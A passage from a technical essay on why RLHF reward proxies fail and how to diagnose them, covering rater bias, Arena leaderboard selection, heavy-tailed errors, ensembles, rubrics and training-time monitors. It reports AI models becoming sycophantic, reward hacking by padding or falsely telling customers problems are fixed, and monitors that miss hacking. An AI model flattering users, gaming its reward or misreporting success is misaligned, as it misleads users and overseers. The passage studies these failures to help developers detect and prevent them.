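Suppose a policy agrees with users 30% of the time. Training raises that to 38% with b = 1 and to about 94% with b = 0.1. The raters have the same slight bias in both cases, but a developer who trained lightly, with b = 1, might never notice it.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process in general. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of change depends on a covariance under the reference policy, as it did with the length penalty, but here the covariance is between endorsing the user's view and the learned reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also warns that most earlier evidence is observational and often doesn't show whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their interaction made a model sycophantic.

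*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for a different problem, in which preferences change with the rater's state. For example, if raters become more lenient when tired, the labels can shift while the policy stays the same. That would be ordinary shift, and a developer could look for it by having raters judge some of the same answers again later.

Sycophancy can also increase without any training on ratings. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before a question, 14 models inappropriately agreed 7.0 points more often on average. This is another reason to separate the effects of the memory changes from those of the thumbs signal in the GPT-4o update.

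### When approval and accuracy differ

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than less sycophantic ones and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again, although the conversations had worsened their judgement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice may have been a valid measure of feeling understood, but it would be an invalid proxy for useful advice.

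Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used instructions to give one model four personas. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the persona told to put accuracy first was right at the end 81.9% of the time. The ordinary model, without special instructions, was right 59.6% of the time, and a strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%. The study also had 200 people discuss policy questions, each with one of the personas. On five-point scales, they rated the accurate persona 0.78 points lower on respect than the ordinary model and 0.64 points lower on satisfaction. Their ratings of the ordinary and strongly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly, despite the 51-percentage-point difference in accuracy on the factual questions.

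Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they did not show that anyone preferred a false answer to a true one. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, and people may have disliked the accurate persona's tone more than its disagreement. A better test would give raters true and false answers to the same question in the same tone.

People don't always prefer more flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) wrote replies at five levels of validation and found that trust and perceived competence were highest at intermediate levels. Training on those ratings might make a blunt model more flattering but would not necessarily make it as flattering as possible.

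### AI raters

AI models can rate far more answers than people can, so developers often use them to replace or assist human raters. In Yu and Rau's study, AI raters put the five levels in the same order as people did but used the scale differently. As with the wide and narrow reward models, that difference matters for reinforcement learning but not for best-of-n, so an AI rater that is a good substitute for people in best-of-n could be a poor one in reinforcement learning.

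An AI rater can also introduce bias through its instructions. Bhattacharjee's group had a model turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into scoring rules, then trained 3-billion-parameter Llama models on the resulting scores. After 1,000 steps, models trained with rules that emphasized a value agreed with users inappropriately about 3 points more often than models trained with rules that suppressed it. The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that scoring rules can cause sycophancy but not how much a typical set of rules causes.

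Agreement between human and AI raters is weak evidence that either is right. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) points out that AI feedback inherits the blind spots of the model that gives it. If that model learned from human preferences, it may favour confident or flattering answers for the same reason people do.

### Public voting and the best of 27

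Chatbot Arena collects human ratings on a very large scale. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, much as chess ratings are calculated from games. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

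Publishing the best of many versions is best-of-n applied to whole models, and it raises the top score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus an error from the limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of 27 is on average 2.0 standard errors above zero, so

expected top score = true score + 2.0 × standard error

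The voters' judgement doesn't have to change for this to happen.

The size of the effect depends on the number of votes. Singh's group entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy, so the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high. The 17-point difference is unsurprising, since two identical models with that standard error would differ by 12 points on average.

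The effect is smaller with more votes. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The best of 50 is about 2.25 standard errors too high, which implies a standard error of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points for 27 versions. A model with a 10-point lead would win about 51.4% of votes against its rival, which is a tiny advantage but can still reorder closely ranked models.

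Singh and colleagues also published a simulation in which 20 versions raised the top score by about 50 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, objects that this result depends entirely on how widely the researchers assumed the scores would vary. It also objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, which seems right. A 50-point gain from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, much more than the error in the real experiment, so most of the simulated gain must come from versions that voters would really prefer.

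Fresh votes remove the part of a score that came from luck. If a version has 2,000 votes from private testing and gets 2,000 more after release, half of the inflation remains when the site pools them, and none remains when it counts only the new votes. LMArena said it would label a model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. LMArena disputes that the testing was unfair, and says any developer could submit private versions if there was capacity.

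But fresh votes come from the same kind of voters, so if one of the 27 versions wins because it flatters people, it will keep winning. The operators defended private testing in a statement quoted by The Decoder, saying that it is good if testing helps developers optimize for the preferences of millions of people. That is true if those preferences are the target, but a developer who wants correct or useful answers also needs to know whether voters recognize them. The preference for agreement with invalid moral claims suggests that they sometimes don't.

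Developers can also train on Arena data. When Singh's group raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. This suggests a model can learn to do well on Arena-style prompts without improving generally. However, as LMArena points out, ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment did not measure the effect on human votes.

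### Checking the raters

To find out whether human ratings are valid, a developer needs better labels to compare them with. Experts can provide these only if they know more about the target than ordinary raters and don't share their biases. Someone who knows a subject well can still be swayed by flattery, for example. Experts must also be able to say what is wrong. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem but did not identify it, and the company gave more weight to the numbers from its users.

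Giving raters more time should help if they make mistakes because they are rushed, which is plausible for programming, where the raters in Wen's study used most of their ten minutes. A developer could test this by giving the same wrong programs to some people for ten minutes and to others for an hour. Extra time will help less when raters lack the knowledge to find an error or enjoy being agreed with. Asking those raters again after a few weeks, when they know how the advice turned out, may help more. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction after the GPT-4o update, but people may stay satisfied with bad advice if they never find out it was bad.

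Tasks with known answers let a developer count the raters' mistakes, provided that the answer key is correct and the model has not seen it. These tasks must also resemble the ones nobody can check, because people who catch errors in programs may still approve of bad personal advice, and a model may behave differently when a user has an emotional stake in the answer. Naveed and Fain's four personas scored between 53.0% and 54.3% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test in which no user expresses an opinion. A developer who checked only that test would have found almost no difference between the persona that usually stuck to the truth under pressure and the one that nearly always abandoned it.

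## Remedies and what each assumes

A developer whose proxy misleads can optimize for it less, make it more accurate or replace it. A remedy that suits a proxy that was invalid from the start can waste effort or do harm when the proxy instead broke under optimization, and vice versa.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Under a KL penalty, moving further from the reference policy requires a larger proxy gain. Early stopping limits the same movement by ending training sooner. Gao and colleagues found that the two had a similar effect in their experiments, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty.

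Both remedies suit a proxy that breaks under optimization, such as the steep proxy from the discussion of Gao's formulas. With the shallow proxy, which was only noisy, the same remedies would lower the gold score, because further optimization was still helping. If a proxy has no relation to the target, stopping early limits the damage, but there is no gain to preserve.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that a KL penalty also does not correct the reward model's errors. If the reward model was trained on another model's outputs, a policy can stay close to its reference policy and still produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

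Early stopping requires knowing when to stop. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. That seems right for a developer who has only proxy scores. A developer with gold labels can save checkpoints, train past the peak in the gold score, and then return to the best checkpoint. But this works only if passing the peak does no lasting harm. The three mainly worry about losing control of a system, which restoring a checkpoint would not undo.

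### Heavy-tailed errors

Limiting the KL divergence may not help if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as

proxy = target + error

An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed and normal distributions are light-tailed.

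Suppose the target is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Two proxies each equal the target plus an error that is independent of it and has a variance of 1, so both have a correlation of 0.71 with the target. The first proxy's errors are normal, while the second's have a probability density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)², so very large errors follow a power law. The table gives the expected target for outputs with a given proxy score.

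| Proxy score | Expected target, normal errors | Expected target, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With normal errors, a score of 10 most likely combines a target value of 5 with an error of 5. With heavy-tailed errors, it is far more likely to come from an ordinary output with an error of nearly 10. Extreme scores are then almost entirely error, and the expected target value returns to the reference policy's average.

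Audit data would probably not reveal the difference. Only about 0.2% of the second proxy's scores exceed 5, so an audit of 500 outputs would contain about one such score. Best-of-100 usually selects an output that scores between 3 and 5, where the proxy is still useful. Best-of-10,000 usually selects one that scores above 10, where the proxy is nearly useless.

A KL penalty need not prevent this. Suppose a policy gives an answer that scores above 1,000 once in every thousand answers, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. With the heavy-tailed proxy, its average score rises by about 1.5 at a KL divergence of only 0.014, while the average target barely changes. If the policy instead seeks scores above 10,000 once in every 10,000 answers, it gains as much at a divergence of 0.002. With normal errors, even the first policy would need a divergence of about 250. Kwa and colleagues prove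 the general result: if the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves any average score you like at a divergence as close to zero as you like. (The chi-squared divergence in Laidlaw's bound would catch the first policy, since its value there is about 4,700.)

They also prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded target, weakening the penalty can raise the target without limit. The outcome depends on how the two tails compare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if target and error both follow power laws and the target's tail is heavier, the correlation between proxy and target among the top scores approaches 1, so the proxy gets better as selection tightens.

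When a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, it is hard to say whether the proxy was invalid from the start or broke under optimization. The large errors existed before optimization, which did not change how the proxy relates to the target, so in that sense the proxy was only noisy. But its gold score rises and then falls, as it would for a proxy that broke. To recognize this case, a developer can draw a very large number of outputs from the reference policy and label the ones with the highest proxy scores. If those are already bad, the proxy could fail without the policy producing new kinds of outputs.

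Capping the scores helps here. If the developer treats every score above 3 as a 3, the expected target among the top outputs is about 1.3, however many outputs the developer draws. But a cap can introduce a new error if the target itself is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

It is unclear how often reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that Starling 7B, the larger of the two, would overrate. Using the best result in 1% of answers would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it could have missed worse errors.

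If those reward models are typical, heavy tails don't explain the overoptimization that Gao's group observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the target. In their example, a proxy scores outputs correctly except when their quality is within one standard deviation of average, where its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the extreme scores go to mediocre outputs, so selecting for extreme scores brings the expected quality back to average.

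Dependence between the error and the target can also make heavy tails worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, analyse a case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the target. Selection then drives the target to its minimum instead of its average, and the decline is faster when the error's tail is thinner. Doubling the score threshold cuts the expected target to an eighth if errors twice as large are eight times rarer, but only to a quarter if they are four times rarer.

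### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models. The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them, but a single model with a large error can still raise the average. Pessimistic scoring guards against this by taking the lowest score, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 2, 2 and 2, and a second answer scores of 6, 1 and 1. The second answer has the higher mean, 2.7. Its lowest score is 1, and with λ = 0.5 its penalized score is −0.1, so both pessimistic rules rank the first answer higher. But if all three models wrongly give a bad answer a 5, every rule ranks it highest.

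Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these rules with a gold model in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed. Under best-of-n, with n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human raters, the improvement was about 75%. With these noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the pessimistic rules did not.

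Under reinforcement learning, pessimistic scoring with an ensemble only reduced overoptimization, but adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score substantially. An ensemble is therefore useful partly because it lets the policy move further from its starting point.

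The gold model in that experiment also limited which errors could occur, because it supplied all the labels, which were correct by definition except for those reversed at random. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. These had very similar accuracy on ordinary data. For the largest size on a summarization task, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, they ranked a different one first more than half the time.

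That diversity improved the ensembles. On the same task, policies using best-of-n beat the reference policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with one whose members did not. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so these figures may be too high. A separate evaluation with PaLM 2 also found that ensembles did better, but it showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning.

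Some errors appeared in every member of the ensemble. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for summary quality. When it was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, so they agree where a developer most needs their disagreement as a warning.

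Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the problem as an effective number of independent judges. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, then

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one audit, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the effective number above 1.8. For the noisy proxy A, four independent copies would raise the correlation with the target from 0.32 to 0.55. Four copies worth only 1.5 independent ones would raise it to 0.38.

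Ensembles can improve a noisy proxy as well as delay its breakdown under optimization, but only to the extent that their members make different errors. If all of them learned from raters who prefer flattery, the average will still favour flattery. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that as an ensemble grows, the optimized policy converges to the best policy for the average reward, which includes any shared bias. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, because the same scores would result if the target were higher and the error lower. Detecting a shared error requires gold labels or other outside evidence.

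Ensembles of different model families can also fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on a reward that averaged the model's own judgements with those of frozen Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, but with longer training it declined while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

### Rubrics

A rubric divides the target into explicit criteria, such as whether a medical answer identifies the correct diagnosis. A judge model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric can help if an ordinary reward model relies on irrelevant features, because the criteria restrict what counts toward the reward.

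Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that distinguishing excellent answers from merely good ones matters most. (This is not the Zhang who built GSM1k.) In their model of optimization, a proxy that ranks the top tenth of answers correctly can guide training well even if it ranks the rest badly. If it reverses the order at the top, performance peaks and then falls. But the model assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores, so a policy cannot gain reward by padding or flattery. Under this assumption, reversing only the top tenth still leaves a heavily optimized policy choosing answers at the 90th percentile, so a severe collapse requires errors further down the ranking.

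To improve a rubric, Zhang and colleagues gave a model two strong answers and asked it to write criteria that distinguished them. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rubrics. For each rubric, the table gives the trained model's win rate against a stronger version of the same model, and the rubric's accuracy on pairs of strong and weak answers.

| Rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | Accuracy, strong pairs | Accuracy, weak pairs |
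|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The first rubric's 40.3% accuracy does not mean it was worse than guessing, because ties counted as errors. Its weakness was present before training, but an audit made up mostly of ordinary answers would have missed it. Accuracy on strong pairs doesn't fully explain policy quality, because the rubric with diverse pairs was slightly less accurate on strong pairs than the previous rubric and still trained better policies.

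GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the comparisons behind the win rates, so part of the improvement may reflect agreement with its preferences. The health results are more convincing because scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics from experts, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. With longer training, the better rubrics delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. A policy can still exploit a lenient judge or anything the criteria leave out. Adding criteria also won't help if the rubric's author is wrong about what makes an answer good.

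### Fresh labels and replacement

Fresh labels on optimized outputs are the most direct repair for a proxy that broke. Zhang and colleagues call them the standard remedy, though a costly and slow one. They repair breakage but not noise, according to the relabelling formula. The remedy assumes that the labels are correct for the new outputs. If optimization has taught the policy to mislead raters, asking the same raters again will add more wrong labels. Fresh labels can also help a reward model that was invalid because it had too little data, but not one whose labels measure the wrong thing.

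In that last case the developer has to replace the measure, which assumes that a better one exists. Replacing a proxy that was valid until it broke can be a mistake. A developer who replaced proxy B, the length score, with the noisy proxy A would lose most of the benefit of choosing among ordinary answers, even though capping the score at 300 words would have fixed the problem. A new measure may also have the same faults as the old one, as OpenAI found when it moved from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro.

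### Monitoring during training

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tried to detect reward hacking while it happened. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Most of the fall was because the model stopped giving answers in the required form. The share of responses in that form dropped from 90.0% before training to 10.9% afterwards. Responses grew until they reached the 256-token limit, which probably cut off the final line where the answer belonged.

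The researchers had an answer key, so they could calculate a true reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. One statistic they tracked was the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of training outputs. It stayed near zero throughout and ended at −0.02, which suggests that the proxy was invalid from the start.

The other statistic was a regret gap:

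regret gap = proxy gain − α × true gain

Both gains are measured from the start of training. The constant α converts units of true reward into units of proxy reward. The researchers estimated it from the first tenth of training, assuming that the two rewards rise together during that period. If they do, the gap stays near zero until the proxy breaks.

That assumption was doubtful here. The first tenth of training was about 47 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, the average proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. Fitting α to the three checkpoints in that period, with accuracy as the true reward, would give about −1.7. With that α, a later fall of 10 percentage points in accuracy would cancel a proxy gain of 0.17, and the gap would show no problem. The actual calculation used rewards from the training outputs, so its α may have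 been different, and the reported gap did end at 1.1. But a statistic calibrated this way can detect only breakage, because the calibration assumes that the early relationship between proxy and true reward is healthy.

The legal proxy was probably invalid from the start and also broke under optimization. It was invalid because nothing in it measured whether an answer was correct. Optimization then made responses too long to finish. Stopping training early or raising the token limit might have restored the missing answers, but accuracy would probably have returned only to about 50%, which was both its starting level and the level expected from guessing. Raising accuracy above that would have required rewarding correct answers.

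A monitor can also fail because it shares features with the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect responses that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Tracking the average gold score directly is safer, as is measuring the proxy's correlation with the target before training instead of assuming it.

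### A sequence of tests

A developer can combine these checks, starting with the one that takes the least effort. The developer first collects gold labels on the reference policy's own outputs and compares answers to the same prompt, then repeats the comparison on ordinary data from new users or a later period, with the policy frozen. Third, the developer trains with shuffled proxy scores to measure how much improvement does not depend on the proxy. The fourth check is a short optimization run with gold labels collected at several levels of optimization pressure. Finally, the developer relabels optimized outputs and trains a new reward model, or refits a probe on current activations.

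| Test | Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels on unoptimized outputs | Near chance, with enough labels | Invalid for this policy | Check the labels, add data or replace the measure |
| Gold labels on unoptimized outputs | Clearly above chance | Valid for ordinary outputs | Test other ordinary data |
| Ordinary shifted data, policy frozen | Much less accurate | Ordinary shift | Label data from the new setting and retrain |
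| Random-proxy control | Gains as much as the real run | Proxy contributed little in this run | Check validity and the spread of scores |
| Several levels of pressure | Gold score rises slowly without falling | Noise | Add data or an ensemble, and keep optimizing |
| Several levels of pressure | Gold score rises, then falls | Breakage or heavy-tailed errors | Return to the peak and label the top-scoring outputs |
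| Several levels of pressure | Gold score falls from the start | Invalid, or the lightest pressure was too strong | Try lighter pressure, then replace the measure |
| Refit or relabel | New proxy works on optimized outputs | Old proxy broke | Restart from the reference policy |
| Refit or relabel | New proxy also fails | Bad labels, too few labels or missing information | Find better raters or another measure |

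Several of these results can occur together, so a developer should keep checking after finding one fault. In an invented example, a reward model is used to train a chatbot that handles software support. The gold label is an expert's judgement of whether the chatbot solved the customer's problem. The reference policy solves it 52% of the time.

The reward model agrees with the experts on 70% of 600 pairs of the reference policy's answers, with a standard error of about 2 points, and on 67% of 600 pairs from customers in a new country. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it is not a clear sign of ordinary shift. The developer then trains the policy and has experts grade 1,500 answers at each of several KL divergences.

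| KL divergence | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average proxy score | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Problems solved | 52% | 57% | 61% | 58% | 49% |

A run with shuffled scores, trained for as many steps as the original run took to reach a divergence of 5, solves 54%, so the reward model accounts for about 7 of the 9 points gained by then. The drop from 61% to 58% might be chance, but the drop to 49% is far too large to be chance. Overoptimization has begun by a divergence of 20, and the policy is now probably worse than before training.

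The experts read the last set of answers and find that many falsely tell customers the problem has been fixed. The reward model had learned to favour this claim because the reference policy seldom made it unless it was true. The developer also labels the highest-scoring answers among 10,000 from the reference policy and finds that most are good, which makes heavy-tailed errors unlikely.

The developer labels 3,000 pairs of optimized answers, adds them to the original data and trains a new reward model. The new model agrees with the experts on 69% of new pairs from the optimized policy, compared with 53% for the old one. The developer then restarts training from the reference policy, and the best checkpoint, at a divergence of 10, solves 65% of problems. Because the developer used those labels to choose the checkpoint, the experts grade another 1,500 answers from it and find that it solves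 64%.
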